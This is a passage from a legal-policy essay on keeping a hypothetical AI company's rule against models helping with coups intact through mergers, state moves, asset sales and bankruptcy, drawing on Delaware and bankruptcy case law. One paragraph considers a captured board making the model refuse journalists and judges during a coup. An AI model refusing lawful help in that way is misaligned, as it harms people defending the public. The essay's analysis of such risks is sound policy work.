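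This reasoning depends on the parties bearing most of the consequences themselves, as a supplier and a customer do when they agree to change a price. If Larch and the institute drop the refusal, they do so without the consent of the people who might live under a dictatorship as a result.

The choice between a careful holder and one with no power to consent depends on how bad a mistaken release would be. Suppose Larch asks to weaken the test 20 times in ten years, 15 of those requests are sensible, and blocking a sensible one costs $100 million. A careful holder might approve 80% of the sensible requests and 10% of the bad ones. It would block three sensible requests, costing $300 million, and allow half a bad one on average. A holder with no power to consent would block all 15 sensible requests, costing $1.5 billion, and allow no bad ones.

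The rigid arrangement is better if an average bad release does more than $2.4 billion of harm. If one bad release in a hundred led to a coup, and the others did no harm, the coup would have to do more than $240 billion of harm. Harm on that scale is plausible from a coup in a large country, but less plausible from a small error in the test's wording. So there is a good case for making the central rule impossible to waive for a few years while leaving the details open to correction.

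### Separating repairs from weakening

According to Davis, Major League Baseball's players' union lets a player change his contract only if the change actually or potentially benefits him. In December 2003 Alex Rodriguez was willing to take a pay cut so that the Texas Rangers could trade him to the Boston Red Sox, and both teams wanted the trade. The union rejected the cut and the trade collapsed. The union was harder to persuade than Rodriguez because it had to consider every other player whose team might ask for the same thing.

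Clause 7 of Larch's draft treats all changes to the test alike, even the correction of an obvious mistake. The founders could replace it with a rule like this:

> A change is a strengthening if every answer that counted as help before it would still count, and Larch and the Tester may make it after telling the Holder. If some answers would stop counting as help, a panel of three reads them. If all three members find that none of those answers would materially help anyone seize or keep power illegally, the change is a repair and takes effect after 30 days' public notice. Any other change is a weakening and needs the Holder's consent, the votes of 80% of the other shares and a 180-day wait, after which the Holder must confirm its consent. For the first five years, nobody may abolish the test or exempt any person, company or government from it.

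Suppose Larch proposes that explaining a past coup should no longer count as help. The Tester applies the old and new wording to 2,000 saved answers and finds that 60 count as help under the old wording and 48 under the new. The panel reads the 12 that no longer count and finds that 11 are ordinary history. The other is a plan to capture a particular country's ministries, thinly disguised as an account of a past coup. Larch would have to narrow its wording and try again, or ask for a weakening.

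Larch should not choose the panel, because its staff would face the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. A university could appoint a historian of coups, a bar association a retired judge, and the institute a security specialist. If all three must agree, one stubborn member can cause a harmless repair to be classified as a weakening, but Larch could still seek consent for it under the slower procedure.

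Saved answers show only what earlier models wrote. A later model might give dangerous help in a way the new wording doesn't cover, so the Tester should also hire people to look for such gaps. A board might also propose 20 small repairs that are harmful only in combination, so the panel should compare each proposal with the original wording as well as the latest version.

Strengthening the safeguards also needs some care. If Larch trained a model to help with only two of the 1,000 test requests, and that result became the new limit, Larch would have a reason never to do better than required again. It should be free to return to the original limit of ten. A model that refuses more requests also isn't always safer. During a coup, a board that sided with the plotters could make the model refuse to help journalists report on the coup or judges resist it, and clause 6 of the draft would allow this.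 The founders could reduce the risk by adding a second set of requests, from people lawfully opposing a coup, that the model must answer.

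## Whether the restriction survives a merger, a sale or a move to another state

A holder that refuses every request for a release can still lose its veto if the company it restrains ceases to exist. Suppose Larch's board forms a subsidiary, Larch Two, with the same charter as Larch but no golden share. The board then takes four steps.

1. Larch and Larch Two agree to merge, with Larch Two as the survivor.
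2. The merger agreement turns each ordinary Larch share into a share of Larch Two, and turns the golden share into $100 in cash.
3. Holders of a majority of Larch's voting stock approve. The golden share carries no vote on ordinary matters, so the institute has no say.
4. Larch Two files a certificate with the state and renames itself Larch.

After the merger, the staff and models are the same, but the charter that contained the veto has no legal force. Section 251 of the Delaware Code, *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, lets a merger agreement cancel shares or convert them into cash, and ordinarily requires only a majority vote. A court might appraise the institute's share, but a share with no dividend is worth almost nothing.

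Under clause 7 of Larch's draft, nobody may change the golden share's terms without the institute's consent. Whether that wording would stop this merger depends on a line of Delaware cases about preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for dividends or repayment and often carries vetoes.

### How mergers defeated vetoes over amendments

By 1989 Time had acquired about half of Warner Communications' common stock, and it planned to get the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would convert Warner's Series B preferred stock into a new Time preferred stock. Warner's charter required two-thirds of the Series B holders to approve any amendment that harmed their rights, and both sides accepted that the deal would harm the holders. In *Warner v. Chris-Craft*, the Court of Chancery still found that the holders had no vote on the merger. The harm would come from the exchange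 of shares rather than the charter amendment, and the merger statute doesn't require a class vote.

That reasoning depends on the doctrine of independent legal significance. If a company acts validly under one section of the statute, it doesn't matter that another section would have blocked the same result. *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (Fioravanti, 2024) illustrates the doctrine with two cases. In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not cancel unpaid preferred dividends by amending its charter, but in 1940 it let a company do so through a merger.

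Different charter wording protected the preferred stockholders of Avatex, a financially weak company. In April 1998, Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the Avatex name. The preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of the new common stock, although they claimed that their existing stock represented all of the company's value. The charter required a two-thirds vote of the preferred stock for any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

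Avatex argued that the clause covered only a merger that Avatex survived, with an amended charter. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Veasey (1998) rejected this argument. In a consolidation, every existing company disappears into a new one, so the word "consolidation" would serve no purpose if the clause applied only to companies that survive. A merger that leaves a charter with no legal force repeals it, so the preferred stockholders could vote.

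The venture capital firm Benchmark had no such wording when it invested $25 million in Juniper, a credit card company. Juniper needed another $50 million in 2002, and only its controlling investor, a Canadian bank, would provide it. The bank wanted new stock that would rank ahead of Benchmark's. Juniper considered amending its charter, realized that Benchmark and the other early investors might block it, and chose to merge with a shell subsidiary instead. The merger would cut the early investors' stake from about 29% to 7%, and the amount due to them first in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

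Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, refused to stop the merger the day before it was due. One clause gave Benchmark's class a vote on authorizing any senior stock. Its wording did not resemble the statute's, but it didn't mention mergers. Another clause gave the class a vote on some mergers and exempted those with wholly owned subsidiaries. Noble took this as some evidence that the drafters had meant to leave mergers out of the first clause. He also thought Juniper might collapse without the money.

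Juniper also argued that the new stock could never rank ahead of the old preferred stock, because the old stock would no longer exist. This argument would suit Larch's board. Noble found it "a little too clever" to rely on heavily, but did not reject it.

These rulings are hard on investors who thought they had a veto. The stockholder in the Trade Desk case urged the court to look at substance instead of form, but Fioravanti answered that businesses need predictable rules and that courts presume drafters know the earlier cases. This is fair to Larch's founders, who can hire good lawyers before they write the charter, but it means they can't expect a judge to add a protection they left out.

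Larch's clause 7 would probably fail. Adding "or otherwise" would not fix it, because a court held in 1992 that those words were too vague to include a merger. Business Law Today warns that leaving out "including by merger or otherwise" could defeat all of a preferred stockholder's protections.

Even the Avatex wording may be too weak to protect a golden share. The Avatex stockholders accepted that their clause would give them no vote if a merger paid them in cash, and Larch's board would offer $100 in cash. Larch's founders should require the institute's consent to any merger, including one with a subsidiary, unless the veto carries over intact.

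### Moving to another state

A company can also leave Delaware by converting directly into a company of another state. Until 2022 a conversion required the approval of every share, voting or not, so the institute could have blocked it with its single share. The legislature then reduced the requirement to a majority of the voting stock.

For companies incorporated before August 1, 2022, lawmakers extended any charter restriction on mergers to conversions, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company incorporated later must name conversions in its charter if it wants to restrict them. In the Trade Desk case, the stockholder's lawyer conceded that a merger would also have avoided the two-thirds vote on amendments. Fioravanti considered this concession fatal to much of the stockholder's argument.

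A conversion leaves the company's debts and contracts in place, so the institute's contract with Larch would survive a move to Nevada. The golden share would survive only if Larch's new Nevada charter included it.

Judges will seldom second-guess a company's decision to move to another state. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025) concerned plans to move Tripadvisor and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, to Nevada. Gregory Maffei effectively controlled both, and the plans would have failed without his votes. Managers had told the boards that Nevada law would give directors more protection from lawsuits. Some stockholders argued that this protection was a private benefit, so Maffei and the directors should have to prove the move was entirely fair.

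The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed, but the Supreme Court reversed and applied the business judgment rule. According to the law firm Morris James, the justices found the effect of Nevada law on unspecified future decisions "too speculative" to count as a material benefit.

Larch's case might be different, because the Tripadvisor stockholders had not pointed to any particular claim that the move would weaken. If Larch left Delaware a week after the institute refused consent, the motive would be fairly clear. Delaware judges ask both whether a board had the power to act and whether it acted equitably, so the institute would have an argument. But it would still have to show more than the loss of an advantage that its own charter terms had failed to protect.

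Moving to another state could also help the safeguard. Liberty TripAdvisor's managers noted that Nevada doesn't require directors to get the best available price in a sale, and lets them consider people other than stockholders. A board that wanted to turn down a high bid to keep the refusal might be safer there than in Delaware. The founders should therefore allow a move that keeps the institute's veto.

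### Putting a holding company on top

A Delaware company can place a new holding company above itself without a stockholder vote, as Google did when it created Alphabet in 2015. Section 251(g) makes this less dangerous to the restriction than an ordinary merger. Every share must become a share of the holding company with the same rights, and the holding company's charter must be practically identical to the old company's. The old company's new charter must also require the holding company's stockholders to approve those of its actions that need stockholder approval.

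The institute would therefore receive an equivalent golden share in the holding company. Larch's restrictions already cover companies it controls, so they would still apply to the subsidiary that runs the models. But the new parent would not be a party to the institute's separate contract, which would remain with the old company.

UPS used an ordinary merger for a similar reorganization in 1999. Its stockholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company with a different charter. The old charter required a larger vote to amend or delete a right of first refusal over shares, but the Court of Chancery held that an ordinary majority could approve the merger.

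Larch's founders could deal with all these routes in one clause:

> 8. Larch will not merge, consolidate, convert, divide or move its legal home without the Holder's consent, even if the only other party is its subsidiary. It needs no consent if the Holder keeps a share with these terms in the company that trains or runs the Covered Models, and if every company that controls that company has signed a contract with the Holder accepting clauses 1 to 5. Nobody may cancel the Holder's share or exchange it for money without the Holder's consent.

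This gives a buyer a way to proceed without asking the institute, which should reassure investors. A buyer that already makes its own models might still offer less for Larch because it would have to submit all of them to the Coup Test. The founders could limit the parent's promise to models built with Larch's weights, code or former staff, but the parent might then have another division build a model without the refusal.

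If Larch ignored clause 8, the institute would be in a better position to get an injunction than Ben & Jerry's was. Noble wrote that taking away a stockholder's right to vote is irreparable harm, and that he would have found such harm if he had thought Benchmark probably had that right.

### Selling or licensing the model

A buyer may want the weights without the company. Section 271 of Delaware's company statute requires a majority stockholder vote before a company sells, leases or exchanges all or substantially all of its assets. Judges read "substantially all" as nearly everything. In 2004 the Court of Chancery let the newspaper company Hollinger International sell the *Telegraph* titles, roughly half of its business by value, without a vote. Larch could probably sell one of several models without a vote too. Even if the statute did require a stockholder vote, the institute could not take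 part in it.

A charter can set a stricter rule than section 271. In *Stream TV v. SeeCubic* (2022), the charter gave a class of stockholders a vote on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all of the company's assets or intellectual property. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this wording was broader than section 271 and declined to use the statute to narrow it.

Unlike the seller of a newspaper, Larch can give a buyer a complete copy of its weights and keep its own, so it could argue that it had disposed of nothing. A clause about selling assets should therefore cover copying and licensing too.

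Companies have already found ways to get most of an AI developer's staff and the use of its technology without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Britain's competition authority treated the arrangement as a merger but allowed it. Under Delaware law it was not a merger, because Inflection still existed and still owned its models. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had duties to the public, but Microsoft did not take on those duties by hiring Inflection's staff.

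Larch can't forbid its engineers to leave, and California, where many AI companies are based, bans most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But a rival that hires a whole team will usually want a license to Larch's technology and a promise that Larch won't sue, and Larch can commit to refusing both.

> 9. Larch will not sell, license, lend or copy the weights or training code of a Covered Model to anyone, or give up its claims against anyone who hires its staff, unless that person has first signed a contract with the Holder accepting clauses 1 to 5. Customers who use a model only on Larch's machines need not sign.

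### Giving up public benefit status

A public benefit corporation can lose its purpose through the same transactions. Until July 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding stock to approve dropping the status or merging into a company without a similar purpose. The legislature then removed that requirement, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. Under the old rule, an investor with 34% of the votes could block either step alone, but that investor now needs other stockholders to vote against it too.

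Lawmakers had a good reason to lower the vote needed to give up public benefit corporation status, because a company may be more willing to adopt the status if it can leave more easily. They also made it easier for ordinary companies to adopt it. In 2021 Veeva, a software company, became the first listed company to convert. A founder who wants the old protection can restore the two-thirds vote in the charter, but the provision must cover mergers and conversions as well as amendments.

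The public may get little notice when a company gives up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. It had dropped that status by May 9, 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its public mission. xAI did not announce the change, and the public had no right to object.

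In March 2025, ten months after the date in those records, xAI merged with Musk's social media company X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business in February 2026 at a reported value of $250 billion. There is no public evidence that xAI removed any safeguard because the company's status had changed.

### What DeepMind obtained from Google

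DeepMind's founders tried to protect their company by getting promises from the buyer. When Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, it agreed to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. *The Economist* reported in 2019 that a separate Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Neither company has published the agreement, and Google never named the board's members.

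DeepMind's founders apparently did not think this was enough, because they spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that one corporation would not control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had rejected the idea and the talks had ended. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In February 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

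Outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the 2014 terms, because they have never seen the terms and the parties may have changed them by agreement. The terms were weak because of who held Google's promise. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled the other party to the agreement. The founders worked for Google, and the former stockholders had already been paid. About 200 DeepMind employees asked Google in 2024 to end its military contracts, but they had no evident right to enforce the terms.

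The same weakness hurt the directors of Ben & Jerry's. To avoid it, Larch's founders should make the institute a party to any agreement with a buyer, give it its own right to sue, and have the buyer publish the terms.

### Buyers who never signed

A buyer that absorbs Larch in a merger may inherit its promises without signing them. Under section 259 of the merger statute, the surviving company takes on all the duties of the company that disappears. For this reason, buyers often use a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer's subsidiary merges into the target and the target survives. Larch would then still be bound by its promises to the institute, but its new parent would not.

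Someone who buys only assets ordinarily takes on none of the seller's obligations. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agrees to take them on, if the buyer is really the old company under a new name, or if the sale defrauds people to whom the seller had obligations. A buyer who knew of the institute's contract and persuaded Larch to break it might also have to pay damages for interfering with it. The institute should therefore publish its contract and send copies to likely buyers, so that none can plausibly claim ignorance.

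The table assumes that the buyer has signed nothing with the institute. It also assumes that Larch is solvent, because a bankruptcy court can sell assets free of some claims.

| Instrument | Buyer merges with Larch | Buyer takes only a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Ends if a majority approves a merger into an ordinary company | Does not bind the buyer |
| Trust that elects directors | Ends if the merger can convert its share without consent | Does not bind the buyer |
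| Golden share without clauses 8 and 9 | A merger can probably eliminate it | Does not bind the buyer |
| Golden share with clauses 8 and 9 | The institute can block the merger | The institute can try to block the transfer, but may be too late afterward |
| Contract with the institute | Binds the surviving company, but not a separate parent | Usually does not bind the buyer, who may owe damages if it knowingly caused a breach |
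| License from an institute that owns the weights | The merged company must obey the license's limits | Limits the buyer if copyright or trade secret law protects the weights |
| Keys held by custodians | The merged company still needs the custodians' approval on Larch's system | An encrypted copy is useless without them; a decrypted copy is not |

Only the license gives the institute a property claim it could assert directly against a third party who has the weights, and that claim depends on unsettled law. The other instruments work mainly by stopping Larch before it hands over the weights, so the institute needs advance notice of any deal. Anthropic's 2024 charter gave its trustees five days' notice before a major transfer of stock, which would be very little time for the institute to read a merger agreement and get to court.

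## Whether the restriction survives insolvency

Suppose Larch borrows heavily to build data centers, loses customers and can no longer pay its debts. It owes $18 billion to lenders with security over its assets and $12 billion to other creditors. One bidder offers $20 billion for the business and would keep the model's refusal to help with coups, while another offers $24 billion and would remove it. Either bid would repay the secured lenders in full, but the other creditors would recover about 17% of what they are owed from the first and 50% from the second. These creditors never made any promise about what the model would refuse, so they will press for the higher bid.

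Larch would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself.

1. **The stay.** Filing automatically stops most lawsuits against Larch and most attempts to control its property. The institute would generally need the bankruptcy judge's permission to seek an injunction in another court. A state attorney general enforcing a safety law could usually carry on, but could not collect money.
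2. **The duty to creditors.** Larch's directors normally stay in charge, but they must now protect the value available to creditors. Directors of a public benefit corporation might argue that they can still weigh its mission. There is little law on the point.
3. **Rejection.** Under section 365, Larch may stop performing a contract if both sides still have substantial duties under it, leaving the other side with a claim for money.
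4. **Sale.** Under section 363, the judge can approve a sale of the whole business, sometimes within a few months. Section 363(f) lets the buyer take it free of other people's interests if certain conditions are met.
5. **The plan.** If Larch reorganizes instead, a plan divides its value among the creditors and can rewrite its charter.

### A veto over the filing itself

The institute might try to avoid this by requiring Larch to get its consent before filing for bankruptcy. Judges won't enforce a plain promise never to file, so lenders have tried to block filings through golden shares instead.

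A Delaware bankruptcy judge voided a lender's veto over a bankruptcy filing by Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, because the veto was "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to file. The company owed the lender more than $140 million. In December 2015 the lender agreed to hold off on enforcing the debt in exchange for a single ownership unit, which it bought for $1, according to Fox Rothschild's *Intervention Energy Holdings Motion to Dismiss Denied in Part* (2016). Another owner held the other 22 million units. The company then gave the lender the veto by requiring every owner to approve a bankruptcy filing, but filed in 2016 without the lender's approval.

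A bank's subsidiary paid $15 million for preferred shares in Franchise Services of North America, a car rental company, and received a veto over bankruptcy. It could convert the shares into nearly half of the common stock. The bank also claimed that the company owed it $3 million in fees. In 2018 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld the dismissal of a bankruptcy filing that the subsidiary had not approved. Justia's summary of the ruling, *Franchise Services of North America, Inc. v. United States Trustee* (2018), says that a genuine stockholder can vote against bankruptcy even if it is also a creditor.

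Two years later, Judge Mary Walrath of the Delaware bankruptcy court declined to follow that decision. Investors who were not creditors had paid about $37 million for most of the preferred stock in the parent of Pace Industries, a manufacturer, and its charter let them veto a bankruptcy filing. When the pandemic closed factories, Pace filed for bankruptcy with a plan that would pay its general unsecured creditors in full and wipe out the stockholders. Walrath let the case proceed despite the veto. Jones Day's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules that Bankruptcy Blocking Right in Debtor's Corporate Charter* (2020) explains that she was the first judge to strike down such a veto when the holder was only a stockholder. She also thought the veto gave the investors a duty to consider the creditors' interests, which they had ignored.

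Later judges have been more willing to enforce these vetoes. In *In re 3P Hightstown, LLC* (2021), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed a filing that lacked the approval of the preferred owners, who had originally invested $500,000 and lent $125,000. The company had no employees, and its owners had agreed that they owed each other no fiduciary duties. In *301 W North Avenue* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois enforced a veto that a lender had required, because the independent manager who held it had to consider the interests of the company and its creditors. The president who signed the filing had testified that he did not recognize the manager's name. The company appealed. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a court also dismissed the clothing retailer Ashley Stewart's case because the required managers had not approved the filing,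 but that requirement came from a court order.

Judges have mostly enforced a veto if the holder had invested real money as an owner, or if the person voting owed duties to the company and its creditors, but have mostly refused if a lender got the veto for a token price. Pace is the main exception, and it matters because Larch could file in Delaware. The company might also be able to file where it has its headquarters, or where an affiliate has already filed, so its board could look for a sympathetic court.

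Larch's institute would have a weak case almost anywhere, because it paid next to nothing for its share and its loyalty is to the public rather than to Larch's creditors. Even a valid veto over a bankruptcy filing might backfire. Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy, and a secured lender can often seize the weights and sell them without a bankruptcy. Chapter 11 would at least pause that sale, so the institute might want Larch to file.

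### What rejection takes away

Tempnology made clothing designed to stay cool during exercise. It licensed its Coolcore trademark to Mission Product Holdings, then filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and rejected the license. It argued that the rejection ended Mission's right to use the trademark.

The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in a passage quoted by Reorg, that rejection "breaches a contract but does not rescind it". She compared the license to a photocopier that a dealer leases to a law firm and promises to service every month. If the dealer goes bankrupt, it can stop servicing the machine, but it can't use rejection to take the machine back. The ruling covers every type of contract, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Supreme Court Decision Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019).

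*Tempnology* therefore protects rights that a company has already handed over, but not promises it has yet to perform. Larch's contract with the institute is mostly a promise about what Larch will not do, so it looks more like the monthly servicing than the photocopier. Mission had a similar problem with the exclusive right it also held to sell some of Tempnology's products. An appeals court had left it with only a claim for money for that right, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision.

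The institute would have one good counterargument, that its right to block a release is not the kind of right bankruptcy can wipe out. Bankruptcy can wipe out a right to an injunction if the breach also entitles the holder to be paid instead. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that this rule did not cover a carpet company's right to stop a bankrupt man from competing with it, although their contract also set damages. But nobody has tested the argument on an AI model, and a contract that let Larch pay instead of performing would undermine it.

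If the institute gets only a money claim, it probably won't get much. If the judge allowed a claim of $500 million, the institute and the other unsecured creditors would share the $6 billion left after the secured lenders were paid. The institute would receive $240 million, compared with the $4 billion that removing the refusal added to the price. If Larch went into liquidation instead, any part of the claim that was a penalty rather than compensation would rank behind ordinary debts. Choosing German law might make the penalty valid but would not improve its rank. A bank bond would be much safer, because the bank itself would owe the money and the stay would not ordinarily protect the bank.

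A license from an institute that owns the weights should survive insolvency better than any of these. If Larch rejected the license, it would lose its permission to use the model. To keep the license, it would have to accept all the terms, including the Coup Test. Larch generally could not transfer a nonexclusive copyright license to a buyer without the institute's consent, and in the federal circuit that includes Delaware, it might need that consent even to keep the license. If so, the institute could shut Larch down by refusing. The founders should have the institute agree in advance that Larch can keep the license and that a buyer can take it over by accepting the test.

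Creditors could still challenge the original transfer of the weights. A court could undo it if Larch received much less than the weights were worth and was either insolvent at the time or left with too little capital. Creditors can usually challenge transfers from the past two years under federal law and about the past four under state law. The founders should therefore transfer the weights while Larch is financially healthy and document what it received in return. A large gift to the institute's endowment carries the same risk.

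### Selling the weights free of the restriction

Courts take a broad view of which "interests" a bankruptcy sale can remove. When American Airlines bought the assets of the bankrupt TWA in 2001, some TWA flight attendants had travel vouchers from the settlement of a sex discrimination case. The appeals court that covers Delaware held that American did not have to honor the vouchers. A buyer of Larch's weights could probably escape the institute's contract in the same way.

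A conservation easement is much harder to remove because the landowner has already given up the right to build. In 1994 a federal appeals court refused to let a bankruptcy trustee sell an Indiana lot free of a neighborhood's building restrictions, because nobody could have forced the neighbors to accept money instead. The same reasoning should protect most recorded conservation easements, although foreclosure on an older mortgage can extinguish one. The institute could make the same argument, but it would first have to show that it had a property right in the weights.

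The custodians of Larch's keys could probably keep refusing to sign. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a city did not violate the stay's ban on controlling a bankrupt person's property merely by keeping cars it had already impounded. A separate rule requires people who hold a bankrupt company's property to hand it over, so the custodians should own their key shares. The agreement should not give them or the institute extra powers when Larch goes bankrupt, because the Bankruptcy Code overrides many such clauses.

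### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of lawsuits over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of about 7 million customers. Its most valuable asset was its customers' genetic data, and it had made promises about that data for years.

According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the company had told customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that it might sell their information along with the business, and that the statement would still apply to the new owner. It added a reference to bankruptcy in 2022. But it also assured customers that they controlled their data, and earlier versions of the statement said it did not sell individual information without explicit consent.

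Under the Bankruptcy Code, a company whose privacy policy restricts transfers of personal information can sell that information only if the sale follows the policy, or if an independent ombudsman reviews the sale and the judge then finds that no other law forbids it. In 23andMe's bankruptcy, the ombudsman, Neil Richards, thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer had understood the terms about a sale in bankruptcy, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). He recommended getting separate consent from every customer. FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) wrote that any buyer should expressly agree to follow 23andMe's privacy policies.

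More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Many settled, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it. California's lawyer told the court, "It has always been a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, then won with an offer of $305 million. Under the deal, 23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary and sell it to TTAM. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) reports that Judge Brian Walsh approved the deal in June 2025 and called it a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense".

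The judge did not require customers' consent. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including the right to delete data, and to follow privacy laws that might otherwise exempt a nonprofit. It also promised not to give personal information to insurers, accepted limits on future sales, and agreed to email customers before the deal closed. About 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts since the filing. California appealed, but a higher court refused to halt the sale during the appeal, and the sale closed in July.

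23andMe's promise survived under unusually favorable conditions. Congress had written a rule for personal data, dozens of states were prepared to object, and the buyer wanted to run much the same business. Larch could not count on any of these. According to Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co*, only the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing counted. If a judge took the same approach to Larch's published policy, the board could weaken it the day before filing.

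Walsh's opinion gives the institute some support because it rejects 23andMe's argument that bankruptcy law overrides state restrictions on transferring data. Walsh relied partly on a 1987 case in which a trustee could not sell certificates issued by a farm cooperative without the consent that the cooperative's bylaws required. The institute's license would contain a similar limit on transfer. But 23andMe also had a fallback, in which TTAM would have taken over the reorganized company through a bankruptcy plan. The company would have kept the data, so the state transfer laws would not have applied. A clause that restricts only the transfer of Larch's weights would have the same gap.

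### Rewriting the charter through a plan

Section 303 of the Delaware Code lets a bankrupt company carry out the court's orders "without further action by its directors or stockholders". The company can amend its charter, replace its board or merge in this way. The golden share's class vote and the 80% vote of other shares would therefore not stop a plan that cancelled the golden share.

The institute could vote against the plan as a stockholder, but the judge can approve a plan even if a whole class of stockholders objects. Such a class is protected mainly by the rule that nobody ranking below it can receive anything, which doesn't help the institute because its share has no economic value. The judge must also find that appointing the new directors is consistent with public policy. The institute might be heard on that question, but it probably couldn't veto the plan.

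A trust that elects directors could lose its influence even earlier. In the bankruptcy of the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, a federal appeals court said in 1986 that stockholders of a bankrupt company can ordinarily still call a meeting to replace the board. But it suggested they would lose this right if the company were insolvent, because they would no longer have a real stake in it. A trust whose share never had any economic value would have a particularly weak claim to that right.

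| Instrument | Likely result in Chapter 11 | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-held share | The court may block new elections, and a plan can cancel the share | High for the plan; moderate for elections |
| Golden share | A plan can cancel it | High, though it might delay an earlier sale |
| Contract with the institute | Larch can reject it and leave a money claim | Fairly high; the right to an injunction is unsettled |
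| Penalty claim | The institute recovers a fraction, or nothing | High, unless a bank or other outsider must pay |
| License from an outside owner | Larch or its buyer must accept the test or stop using the weights | Moderate, because copyright may not protect weights |
| Key held in escrow | Custodians can keep refusing, but cannot stop use of a decrypted copy | Moderate; no close precedent |
| Recorded easement on land | The buyer takes the land with the restriction | High, unless an older mortgage comes first |

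### Keeping the weights outside the bankruptcy

Larch could put its weights in a separate company, Larch Weights, which would license them back to Larch and do nothing else. Lenders often require borrowers to hold a building in this kind of company, which takes on almost no debt, keeps its own accounts and needs an independent director's consent to file for bankruptcy. Lawyers call such a company bankruptcy-remote, though it is "not bankruptcy proof", as Dechert's *Bankruptcy Blocking Rights* puts it.

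The founders could put the golden share in Larch Weights, which would be much better than having one only in Larch. If Larch went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its stock in Larch Weights, but Larch Weights would not be in bankruptcy. Larch's bankruptcy plan could not use section 303 to rewrite the charter of a separate, solvent company, so the buyer would own Larch Weights with the golden share still in place.

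It would work only if the two companies were really separate, because courts occasionally combine the assets of companies that mixed their affairs. The independent director would also have to consider the interests of Larch Weights and its creditors, and could not simply vote as the institute wished. In 2009 the shopping mall owner General Growth replaced the independent directors of several subsidiaries shortly before those subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy. The court let the filings stand even though the subsidiaries had strong cash flows, as Jones Day's *Chapter 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) recounts. Larch should therefore have no power to replace the director without the institute's consent.

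The director's fee would be small, but borrowing would cost more. If lenders could not take the weights as security and charged one percentage point more on $18 billion, Larch would pay an extra $180 million a year. It would also find it harder to raise emergency money, which would make insolvency more likely. Larch Weights would have to own every new model from the start, or the most valuable one might be left outside it.

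### English administration

In an English administration, an outside insolvency practitioner (the administrator) takes over from the directors and must act in the interests of the creditors as a whole. A lender with security over substantially all of the company's assets can usually appoint an administrator without a court hearing, so a golden share that blocked the directors from filing would not prevent administration.

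The administrator has fewer formal powers over the restriction than an American bankruptcy court. English law has no general equivalent of section 365 or section 363(f), and an administrator cannot rewrite the company's articles alone. A golden share written into the articles could therefore last longer in England, although since 2020 a court has been able to approve a separate restructuring plan over the objection of a whole class. But the administrator can stop performing the institute's contract, and the institute would need permission to sue. The administrator can also sell the business without a stockholder vote, sometimes on the day of the appointment, which would leave the golden share in a company that no longer had a model.

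## Who could sue, and in which court

A judge can enforce Larch's restrictions only after someone with standing (the legal right to bring the case) sues. That person must also learn of the board's plan in time, be able to pay lawyers, and want to win.

### Who has the right to sue

The institute has the clearest right to sue. It can ask a court to enforce the terms of its golden share, and can sue on its contract with Larch. These rights belong to the institute itself, so it doesn't need the board's cooperation. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must usually first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be pointless.

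Other stockholders can ask a court to stop an act that the charter forbids. They need only one share to sue, and Open Casebook notes that Delaware also sets no minimum holding for derivative suits in an ordinary corporation. But most stockholders would lose money if they won. If removing the refusal is worth $4 billion to Larch, an investor with 1% of the company would lose $40 million by blocking it.

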